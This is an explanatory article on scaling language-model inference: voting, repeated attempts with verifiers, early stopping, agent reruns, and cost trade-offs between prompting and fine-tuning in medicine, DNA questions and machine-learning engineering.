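A model that is right 5% of the time produces at least one right answer in 20 attempts 64% of the time, and in 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. The first attempt adds 5 percentage points to the chance of at least one right answer, and the twentieth adds 1.9. With a perfect verifier, extra attempts never do harm, so enough of them can make up for a very weak model as long as its chance of being right on each attempt is above zero.

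A majority vote needs no verifier, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. With two possible answers and an odd k,

chance that the vote is right = sum of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j) over every j above k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k votes. Eleven votes raise 60% accuracy to 75%, and lower 40% accuracy to 25%. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. At 40% it beats six wrong answers with 10% each, but it loses to a single wrong answer with 45%.

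### What 40 votes or 250 attempts bought in 2024

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, tested plain voting with up to 40 calls per question. They used "agent" to mean a single call, though in the basic version the calls never communicated. The table gives accuracy in percent with one call and with 40. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and HumanEval contains short programming problems. Two programs are rarely identical, so on HumanEval they chose the program whose text was most similar to the others.

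| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35 → 59 | 3 → 9 | 42 → 51 | 14 → 18 |
| Llama2-70B | 54 → 74 | 5 → 11 | 55 → 60 | 24 → 33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73 → 85 | 29 → 39 | 59 → 70 | 67 → 73 |
| GPT-4, one call | 88 | 40 | 77 | 88 |

Voting helped everywhere, and on GSM8K, Llama2-13B with about 15 votes matched a single answer from Llama2-70B. But 15 calls to the 13-billion-parameter model take about 2.8 times the compute of one call to the 70-billion-parameter model if the answers are equally long, so one call to the larger model would have been better for anyone able to run both. Li and colleagues also built an artificial arithmetic task with adjustable difficulty. The gain from voting grew as the numbers got bigger but shrank for the largest numbers, probably because the right answer was no longer the most common one.

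Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated attempts with a verifier in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, each attempt is a whole agent run, and the project's test suite checks the result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues in one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one fix passed on 56%, while the best single-attempt system of the time reached 43%. Small models gained even more on MATH, where Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

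They also compared dollar costs on SWE-bench Lite, with all three models in the same scaffold:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

The cheap model clearly did better, but only because the benchmark's tests were used to pick out the successful attempt. A developer with a new bug doesn't have the tests that would confirm the fix. The tests were also unreliable on 11.3% of the issues, though the results were similar when those issues were excluded.

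A similar comparison on mathematics gave the opposite result. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, built SELF-POT, a benchmark that counts the cost of every call. On its 60 competition problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 46 right with one answer each, at $0.051 a problem, and 50 with a vote of three, at $0.144. Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right with one answer each, at $0.103. Opus charges about 17 times as much per output token, but one answer from it cost only twice as much, so Flash must have written roughly eight times as many tokens. A cheap reasoning model therefore leaves much less room for extra calls than its token price suggests. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the peak rate, the vote would cost $0.072 and be a sensible choice for someone who can accept 50 out of 60. On 100 programming problems, Flash solved 99 with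 one answer each, at $0.013 a problem, less than half what Opus cost.

### When more votes lower the score

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times and took the most common answer to each. On AVERITEC, a fact-checking set, accuracy first rose with the number of votes and then fell. They call a question easy if the model's most common answer is right, and hard if it is wrong. The model gave the right verdict on one easy claim 67% of the time. On one hard claim it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so with enough votes that error becomes almost certain.

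Take two possible answers, and let a share α of the questions be easy, with accuracy p₁ on each call, and the rest hard, with accuracy p₂. Voting pushes the easy questions toward 100% and the hard ones toward 0%, so overall accuracy ends up at α. If p₁ is further from 50% than p₂ is, the easy questions settle first. After that, extra votes mostly do damage. Where accuracy rises and then falls, the best number of votes is about

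k* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Suppose one call gets 85% right on the easy questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% right on the hard ones. It then gets 67% right overall. The formula puts the best number of votes at 5.2, and five votes do get the most right, at 71%. Seven votes do slightly worse, and with very many votes accuracy falls to 60%. If instead the hard questions are further from 50% than the easy ones, accuracy can fall first and recover later. Chen and colleagues' model correctly predicted the best number of calls on all their synthetic data, but it needs a sample of questions with known answers to estimate the difficulty. Including the cost of the calls, which they left out, would lower the best number further.

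### Why the gains slow down across a benchmark

Brown and colleagues' results don't fit the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k if every issue has the same p. At 15.9% per attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues and 250 attempts practically all of them. The actual figures were 29.6% and 56%. Across most of their tasks the shortfall followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in k divides the shortfall by the same factor:

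−log(share solved) ≈ a × k^−b

When the share solved is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share unsolved. A power law falls much more slowly than the exponential decline the formula predicts for a single problem.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how both can be true. They went back to the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and plotted each problem separately. On every one the shortfall fell exponentially, as it should. The power law appears only in the average, because p varies between problems and a few have a very small p. If f(p) describes how the problems are distributed over p, then

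average share unsolved = ∫ (1 − p)^k × f(p) dp

and if f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero, this comes to about C × Γ(b) × k^−b for large k, where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. After k attempts the model has solved nearly every problem whose p is well above 1/k. The ones left over have a p of about 1/k or less, and their share of the benchmark shrinks as k^−b.

In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1 and the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9% unsolved. If p were 50% for every problem, ten attempts would leave 0.1%. When more of the problems are very hard, b is smaller, and at b = 0.3 each halving of the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

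Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up near zero. A developer can therefore estimate the distribution of p from a modest number of samples and use it to predict the average success rate at a much larger k. On synthetic data, this method cut the error in b by about a factor of ten compared with fitting the curve directly. It still relies on a guess about the problems with no success in the sample, since a problem the model solves once in a million attempts looks the same as one it can never solve.

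### The best answer drawn and the answer selected

The discussion of k attempts has so far assumed a way to recognise a right answer. Brown and colleagues measured what happens without one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of MATH problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) had to choose the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote won't select a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. It may still be possible to recognise such an answer by its reasoning, because when they read 105 solutions with right final answers to GSM8K problems, over 90% also had valid reasoning.

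In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) found the same gap in a contest with 50 olympiad-level problems and a five-hour limit on one chip. Voting over up to eight answers from gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 over 21 runs, with a best score of 42. The organisers estimated that 20 attempts would include a right answer for about 45.5 of the problems. Some of that difference comes from using 20 attempts instead of eight, so it overstates what better selection alone would add. Changing the prompts to make the answers more varied did not reliably help. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 31.0 with eight votes but only 26 with 32, because each attempt got less time.

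Making several attempts and choosing poorly among them can give worse results than answering once. On SELF-POT's programming problems, five cheap models each wrote three programs per problem, and in 457 of 500 cases at least one program was right. When the same model judged which program to submit, 376 submissions were right, compared with 419 when it answered once. Many of the losses occurred because the judging step returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the count to 437. Running the example tests from the problem statement and submitting the program that passed the most raised it to 453, and cost 12 to 49% less than using the judge. In mathematics, where there was nothing to run, the judge got 186 right and a vote among three answers got 182, a difference well within chance. The vote was 12 to 21% cheaper.

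A verifier that reasons at length about each candidate uses a lot of compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) gives the total as N × (1 + M) long generations for N candidates checked M times each, so 16 candidates checked four times each take 80. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), this kind of verifier beat voting when both had the same number of candidates, but not when both had the same compute. It needed eight times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. Using the checks more carefully helps. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a policy that ranked candidates first and adjusted how many to generate and check succeeded in every trial on a set of contest mathematics problems, while a fixed plan with the same budget succeeded in 74.4%.

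### Votes that fail together

The mathematics of voting assumes independent errors. If errors have an average correlation ρ, then N votes are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Eight votes at ρ = 0.3 count as 2.6, and no number of votes can count as more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. When one model supplies all the votes, the correlation comes from the questions. Each call is a fresh draw, but a question that misleads the model once will usually mislead it again, which is Chen and colleagues' hard question in another form.

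Repeated answers from a recent model can be almost perfectly correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84 between repeated judgments by the same model, and taking three votes barely reduced the model's losses. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B answered each GPQA Diamond question five times, and in 87.5% of the sets all five answers were the same. Even a perfect selector would have added only 3 points. A language model used as the selector corrected 5 of the 18 recoverable cases but got 15 wrong that had been right.

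Using different models gives more variety, but they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agree more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

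The format matters for the same reason in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models. When GPQA was multiple choice, there was almost no question that every model missed. When the same material was free-response, some questions had no correct answer from any model, so no vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers can get those right.

### Stopping when the votes agree

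Most questions don't need the full number of votes. A common stopping rule, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023 and *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes, uses only the vote counts of the top two answers, v₁ and v₂. With a uniform prior on the leader's true share, it computes the probability that the share is above one half from a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution and stops when that probability passes a threshold. At a 95% threshold, four identical answers are enough (96.9%). With one dissenting vote, the leader needs six votes in total (96.5%).

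*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) used a related rule that also takes the model's confidence into account. Over five reasoning benchmarks, it cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy. Stopping early loses some speed, because the system has to see some answers before it decides whether to ask for more. It also can't correct the result on a hard question, where the votes may quickly agree on the wrong answer.

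Voting takes more model calls when the top two answers are close. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work showing that the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, whereas the number of attempts needed with a verifier grows with the inverse of the gap. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many votes, but only twice as many verified attempts. So adding voters on every question gains little accuracy for the extra tokens. In *EMS* (2026), going from 9 to 13 voters on GPQA used 29.9% more tokens, even with early stopping, and raised accuracy by 1.52%.

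For very small models, it can be better to decide first whether to vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared a vote of five with the model's single most likely answer, using models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Voting gained 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight settings and lost 3 points in the other. In every setting, it also turned right answers wrong on 3 to 10.5% of the questions. In most of those cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A test on the first answer, based largely on how confident the model was in each token, let them skip 45 to 99% of the votes. They estimate that this kept about 98% of the accuracy, but with 200 questions per setting, the margin of error is wide.

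The same idea works across different models. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) trained a system to choose which models to call for each query. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at up to 98% lower cost.

### Repeating a whole agent run

When agents vote on an answer, each one repeats all the searches and tool calls. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, measured how voting affects accuracy and token use with Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages), FEVER (fact-checking) and GSM8K. The table gives accuracy, with token use relative to a single run in brackets.

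| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| Vote of three runs | 44.4% (3.0×) | 63.3% (3.1×) | 79.2% (3.1×) |
| Three runs, merged by a further call | 42.8% (3.9×) | 66.7% (4.3×) | 87.7% (3.7×) |
| One run, then one revision of the answer | 39.2% (1.4×) | 63.7% (1.7×) | 85.9% (1.3×) |
| Up to seven runs, with a critique after each | 46.0% (5.1×) | 78.4% (5.3×) | 84.7% (1.5×) |

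On GSM8K, a single revision gained 10.2 points, nearly as much as merging three runs, and used 28% more tokens. Revision hardly helped on the two search tasks, probably because rereading a run can't supply a fact that the search missed. A second search often missed it too. Voting gained 1.1 points on FEVER, less than the variation between repeats of the experiment. A single run used the fewest tokens per correct answer on all three benchmarks.

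The last row is too favourable, because those agents stopped as soon as their answer matched the true one, which no deployed system could check. Simhadri's comparison under token budgets has a similar weakness. It sorts the questions by how many tokens they turned out to use and allocates the budget to those that used the fewest first. The advantage of single runs at low budgets is still plausible, given how many more tokens each of the other methods uses.

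Voting on every step of a run, instead of on its result, can lower an agent's success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent proposed up to 20 next actions at each step and took the most common one. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with 20, probably because proposals for the same action in different words split the vote.

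Choosing among attempts before they finish looks more promising. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests this with eight attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of GitHub issues. A judge that saw at most the first 60 steps of each attempt closed about half the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. With Nemotron 3 Ultra as the agent, it chose better than the best method that waited for all eight attempts to finish, and used 64.8% fewer tokens.

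## Prompting and sampling against fine-tuning, in medicine and laboratory science

Few organisations can pre-train a model, but many can fine-tune one. Their choice is usually between paying once for fine-tuning and paying on every question for a longer prompt and more calls. Two well-known comparisons reached opposite results. On medical exam questions in 2023, an untuned general model making five calls beat a fine-tuned one making 44. On questions about DNA in 2024, a small trained agent matched a much larger untuned model at about a hundredth of the price per run. Both results depend a good deal on which models the researchers chose to compare.

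### Medprompt against Med-PaLM 2

The MedQA test set has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In early 2023 Med-PaLM 2, which Google built by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2, had the highest score. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training data consisted of 193,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and a similar Indian collection, plus 64 consumer health questions with long answers, which Google weighted to make up a quarter of the mixture.

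Med-PaLM 2 also used many calls, 44 per question, in a procedure called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 answers with their reasoning. It then reads all 11 and writes an improved answer, 33 separate times, and the most common of those 33 becomes the final answer.

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues, a team based mainly at Microsoft, tested whether GPT-4 could do better without fine-tuning in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* Their method, Medprompt, starts with preparation that is done only once. An embedding model turns each training question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors close together. GPT-4 then writes step-by-step reasoning and an answer for each training question. The system discards any question GPT-4 gets wrong, on the assumption that the reasoning is unreliable too.

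For each new question, Medprompt finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt as worked examples, with reasoning written by GPT-4. It calls the model five times and takes the most common answer, shuffling the answer options each time because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions in the list regardless of their content. The procedure is not specific to medicine. On eight exam sets outside the main medical suite, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, it scored 7.3 points higher on average than a plain prompt.

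| System | Medical fine-tuning | Calls per question | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, five fixed examples | Yes | 1 | 79.7% |
| GPT-4, five examples | No | 1 | 81.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2, vote of 11 | Yes | 11 | 83.7% |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | Yes | 44 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4-base, five examples | No | 1 | 86.1% |
| Med-PaLM 2, version tuned only on MedQA | Yes | Up to 44 | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | No | 5 | 90.2% |
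| GPT-4 with Medprompt, 20 examples | No | 11 | 90.6% |

Nori and colleagues added the components one at a time. Written-out reasoning gave 3.4 points, worked examples 2.2 and the shuffled vote 2.2. More than two thirds of the gain therefore came from a better prompt for a single call, though that call has to read and write more tokens. The components overlap, so adding them in a different order would give somewhat different numbers. GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples used its own reasoning than when they used reasoning clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, 86.9% against 83.8%.

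This comparison is only partly a test of prompting against fine-tuning, because the two systems started from different models. With five examples and a single call, GPT-4 without medical fine-tuning was already 1.7 points ahead of Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4-base, a version OpenAI had not yet trained as an assistant, came within half a point of Med-PaLM 2's best score in one call. Neither paper's main results include PaLM 2 without the medical training, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning added.

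Med-PaLM 2 also used extra calls at inference. Ensemble refinement, which added 43 calls per question, raised its MedQA score by 5.7 points to 85.4%. On two other sets it scored lower than a single call, falling from 79.2% to 75.0% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, and from 95.2% to 92.3% on a professional medicine exam.

The count of five calls against 44 leaves out Medprompt's preparation, which takes one GPT-4 call for each of MedQA's 10,178 training questions. Spread over a test of 1,273 questions, that adds about eight calls per question. The total of 13 is still well below 44, and the added calls per question fall as more questions arrive. Medprompt also needs the same labelled questions as a fine-tune, but it looks them up when a question arrives, whereas fine-tuning uses them to change the model's parameters. Neither paper gives a price for the fine-tuning, so the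 break-even volume can't be calculated.

Nori and colleagues hid a fifth of each dataset until they had settled on the method, and Medprompt scored slightly higher on the hidden part (91.3% on average, against 90.6% on the rest). This greatly reduces the risk that they had fitted the prompt to the test, though some of the questions may still have been in GPT-4's pre-training data. They tested only multiple choice, where Medprompt can take a vote among five answer letters. That vote has no direct equivalent for long answers, which Google had also trained Med-PaLM 2 to write for patients. On 1,066 consumer questions, physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

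### Which medical fine-tuning still pays

Later work has compared models of the same size, which gives a cleaner estimate of what fine-tuning adds. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 against MedGemma, its medical version. Each model answered every MedQA question three times, and Buskila took the majority answer. MedGemma scored 53.3%, about seven points above Gemma 3's 46.4% but still 28 points below what untuned GPT-4 had scored with one call three years earlier.

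Medical training sometimes adds nothing measurable. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models appraise biomedical research articles, and compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Only one pair, Qwen3-8B and its medical version, differed by more than chance would explain. In *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) call the belief that medical models are inherently superior the "specialisation fallacy".

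Training a model on a particular task has worked better than training it on the subject. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) tested how well models question a patient before a doctor's appointment. MedGemma did poorly despite its medical knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on 3,000 such conversations, written by language models and checked by clinical experts. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions matched or beat GPT-4.1. The 72-billion version got slightly worse on one measure, possibly because 3,000 conversations were too few for a model of that size. The training data for general models already includes plenty of medical text, but probably few good examples of structured patient interviews.

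### What o1 made unnecessary

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and the Microsoft group repeated its experiments with it. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples, nearly six points above GPT-4 with Medprompt. RL training had taught o1-preview to reason step by step, as Medprompt had prompted GPT-4 to do, and OpenAI advised against asking for such reasoning in the prompt.

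Five worked examples significantly lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, and across all the benchmarks the effect of worked examples was neutral or negative on average. Voting still raised accuracy on every benchmark. Prompts that encouraged the model to take its time also helped, by making it write more reasoning tokens. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt outscored o1-preview on only one of nine benchmarks, an exam on clinical knowledge, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

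To check that o1-preview had not just memorised old exams, Nori and colleagues built a test from 275 questions in Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, held after the model's training data ended. The model scored 98.2% on the original Japanese text, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

The paper also gives the price of answering all 1,273 MedQA questions, at October 2024 rates:

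| Method | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost of each further right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a few examples | 88% | $5 | |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | 92% | $50 | $0.88 |
| o1-preview, vote of five | 96% | $500 | $8.84 |

The last column follows from the others, because four points on 1,273 questions is about 51 more right answers. The final step may be cheaper than it looks, because Nori and colleagues list the same 96.0% for o1-preview with a plain prompt, and a single pass should cost about a fifth as much as a vote of five. At $100, each further right answer would cost about $1. Some MedQA questions have wrong labels or missing information, so scores are already close to the ceiling, and the benchmark is a poor test of what voting adds to a strong model.

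### A small trained agent for DNA questions

In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) at FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, tested whether training could raise a small open model to the level of a frontier one. Their main test was SeqQA, a set of textbook-style multiple-choice questions about DNA, such as how many fragments remain after an enzyme has cut a sequence. The agent has tools that simulate laboratory steps and search sequence databases, and it needs 7 to 10 model calls per question.

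Llama-3.1-8B solved 1% of SeqQA before training, too little for it to learn from its own successes. Narayanan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,841 successful runs by a larger model. They then used expert iteration, in which they ran the agent on the training questions, added its successful runs to the training set, and continued fine-tuning. Eight rounds added 14 points.

The small trained agent reached 86% on the test questions with a vote of 32 runs, and 89% with 945 runs. Narayanan and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about how it compares with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one place they put the small agent clearly ahead at every number of votes, and in another they call Sonnet with voting the best setting and say the small agent reached the same accuracy on SeqQA. In both accounts, the small agent at least matched Sonnet. The test had 140 questions,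 so a score of 89% has a margin of error of about five points.

On LitQA2, where the agent has to find answers in the research literature, training helped less. It raised the small agent's single-run accuracy from 30% to 72%, slightly above a single Sonnet run. But Sonnet with voting reached 89%, which the small agent did not match with any number of votes.

A SeqQA run cost $0.07 on average with Sonnet, about 106 times the $0.00066 average with the trained Llama. At those prices, a vote of 32 Llama runs costs about two cents, less than a third of one Sonnet run. A vote of 945 costs $0.62, about 30 times as much as the vote of 32, and adds three points of accuracy. Human contractors with PhDs earned between $4 and $12 per question.

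These prices cover only inference and leave out several other costs. The $0.03 per million tokens is what providers charged for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which many customers share. A model trained on SeqQA would probably have no other customers, so its owner may need a dedicated machine. *AgentFloor* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, prices a rented H100 chip at $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day. That would pay for about 860 Sonnet runs, so Sonnet would be cheaper for anyone doing fewer runs than that each day. Narayanan and colleagues point out that an 8-billion-parameter model also runs on many laptops, which avoids the rent but limits the speed.

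The price also excludes training. If each of the 2,841 demonstrations cost as much as a Sonnet run, together they cost about $200, not counting the failed runs that the researchers discarded. Each later run saves nearly the price of one Sonnet run, so the agent has to answer about as many questions as it had demonstrations to recover that amount. Training costs also include GPU time for fine-tuning and eight rounds of practice, and the salaries of the people who built the tools and the training code.

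The Sonnet agent may also have been easy to match. The trained agent had learned the benchmark's conventions, such as that SeqQA counts positions in a sequence from 1 while the tools count from 0. Narayanan and colleagues don't describe giving Sonnet any worked examples, though they could have drawn some from the 500 training questions. Medprompt had shown a year earlier how much such examples could help a general model. Unlike in the medical comparison, where the untuned model received the careful prompting, here only the tuned model was prepared for the task.

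### ML-Agent and its break-even

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports what it took to train an agent for machine-learning engineering. The agent receives a dataset and a simple working script, then edits and runs the script to try to improve the result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 runs by GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, across nine tasks. They then applied RL to single steps taken from those runs, because playing out a whole run for every update would have taken hours.

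The three stages cost $214.47 for the GPT-4o-mini runs, $79.20 for fine-tuning and $29.14 for RL, $322.81 in all. ML-Agent then costs less than $0.01 a run. The break-even is the formula from the opening section, with the saving per run as the denominator:

runs to repay = $322.81 / (cost of a run with the other agent − cost of a run with ML-Agent)

Liu and colleagues give the result for eight model-scaffold combinations. Dividing $322.81 by each result gives the saving per run. The last column is the average improvement over the starting script on 13 tasks, ten of which were new to ML-Agent.

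| Agent | Runs to repay ML-Agent | Saving per run | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in MLAB | 1,518 | $0.213 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 in MLAB | 1,633 | $0.198 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1,901 | $0.170 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5 in ML-Master | 3,945 | $0.082 | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 in MLAB | 4,262 | $0.076 | 6.8% |
| ML-Agent | | | 16.4% |

The formula assumes equal quality, but GPT-5 scores higher than ML-Agent in all three scaffolds. The averages also slightly understate GPT-5's lead. In MLAB, the scaffold ML-Agent itself uses, GPT-5 scored −46% on a leaf-classification task, with a spread of 117 points between runs. Without that task, GPT-5's average would be 23.5% and ML-Agent's 16.6%. The case for ML-Agent is much stronger against DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, because ML-Agent was both cheaper and better in every scaffold.

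The $322.81 is also too low. The $214.47 covers only OpenAI's charges for GPT-4o-mini, but each of the 10,000 runs also executed real training scripts for up to 30 minutes. That could add up to 5,000 machine-hours, which would cost $2,500 at $0.50 an hour and raise the break-even against GPT-5 in MLAB from 1,633 runs to about 14,000. Leaving script execution out of the price per run after deployment matters little because every agent has that cost, but only ML-Agent has the cost of collecting training data.

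RL was the cheapest of the three stages, at $29.14, and produced nearly all the benefit on unfamiliar tasks. After fine-tuning alone, the agent's average improvement on the ten new tasks was close to zero. RL on three tasks raised it to about 3%, on six tasks to 6%, and on nine tasks to 16%. But with RL and no fine-tuning, the agent did worse than the starting scripts.

Other results also favor smaller models for narrow agent work. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for small models, cites an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to choose among more than 10,000 tools, that beat a 402-billion-parameter model on ToolBench, a test of calling real software interfaces. It also cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could replace 40 to 70% of large-model calls in three open agent frameworks. They also estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less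 than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

### Reusing a strong model's runs without training

A strong model's runs can also help a weak one without fine-tuning. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first had Claude Sonnet 4.5, the teacher, carry out a few hundred tasks and stored every step with its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini, the student, then did the remaining tasks. At each step, the system retrieved the teacher's most similar steps and put them in the student's prompt, and the student proposed an action three times. If all three proposals agreed, the system carried out the action. Otherwise, the teacher took that step.

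This method resembles Medprompt, with a stronger teacher model added as a fallback. The worked examples helped weak student models a lot. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the student alone succeeded 18% of the time. It reached 87% with retrieved examples and 96% with the teacher as a fallback, compared with 89% for the teacher alone. The cost per task fell from $0.059 to $0.024.

The 500 stored runs cost $29.50, and at a saving of $0.035 per task they repay themselves after 843 tasks. When the demonstrations are the only upfront cost, the break-even depends on just two numbers:

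tasks to repay = number of demonstrations / share of the teacher's cost saved

Even this overstates the expense for a large batch of tasks, because the teacher's runs complete tasks that needed doing anyway. The savings therefore start with the first task the student takes over.

The method was more limited on the harder tasks of AppWorld, where an agent writes code that works across applications such as email and calendars. The student with examples and fallback succeeded on 66% of tasks, against 83% for the teacher, at 29% of the cost. Each success cost $0.26 with the student and $0.71 with the teacher, so the student is the better buy if a test can catch its failures. On roughly the hardest third of the tasks, the student succeeded on 43% and the teacher on 71%. In 33 of the 48 failures that Sarukkai and colleagues could explain, no retrieved example showed the operation the student needed,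 though the exact share is uncertain because they used a language model to make those judgments.

They also tried fine-tuning. On ALFWorld, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini reached 94%, about the same as the examples with fallback. On AppWorld, OpenAI's service failed on their training data, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B solved none of the tasks even though its training had seemed to go well. More skilled engineers might have got it to work, but the attempt shows that spending F can produce nothing useful, a risk that break-even formulas leave out.

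### When a fine-tune goes out of date

The saving in a break-even formula is measured against the best general model available, which keeps changing. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on March 14, 2023. GPT-4-base's score of 86.1% came out on April 12, so the fine-tuned model's advantage had nearly disappeared within a month. Eighteen months after the announcement, o1-preview beat Med-PaLM 2 by almost ten points with a plain prompt.

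Falling prices can end a fine-tune's usefulness even if its quality stays competitive. If a general model of equal quality costs C per run today and that price halves every h months, it reaches the fine-tuned model's price c′ after

h × log₂(C / c′)

months. Take ML-Agent at $0.01 a run against GPT-5 in MLAB at about $0.21, and suppose that the price of GPT-5's results halves every six months. The saving then disappears after about 26 months. Over that whole period, somebody who does one run a day saves about $44. ML-Agent therefore has to do more than seven runs a day to earn back its $322.81 at all. With constant prices, seven runs a day would have repaid it in under eight months.

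A small agent fine-tuned to undercut GPT-5 on price now also has to undercut Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. *AgentFloor* found that Gemma matched GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks, with both succeeding about 60% of the time. Each success cost $0.0327 with GPT-5 and $0.0022 with Gemma on a desktop computer, a 15-fold difference. With Gemma on a rented H100, the difference was only about threefold.

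The training data usually remains useful after the model is replaced. Two thirds of ML-Agent's budget went on the GPT-4o-mini runs, which its owner could reuse to train a newer small model for about $108. Compared with using GPT-5 in MLAB, it would take about 550 runs to recover that cost. However, a new base model probably needs both training stages again, and a new round of testing. When Liu and colleagues applied RL directly to three other versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one produced no valid actions, another got worse overall, and the third improved on tasks it had trained on but got worse on new ones.

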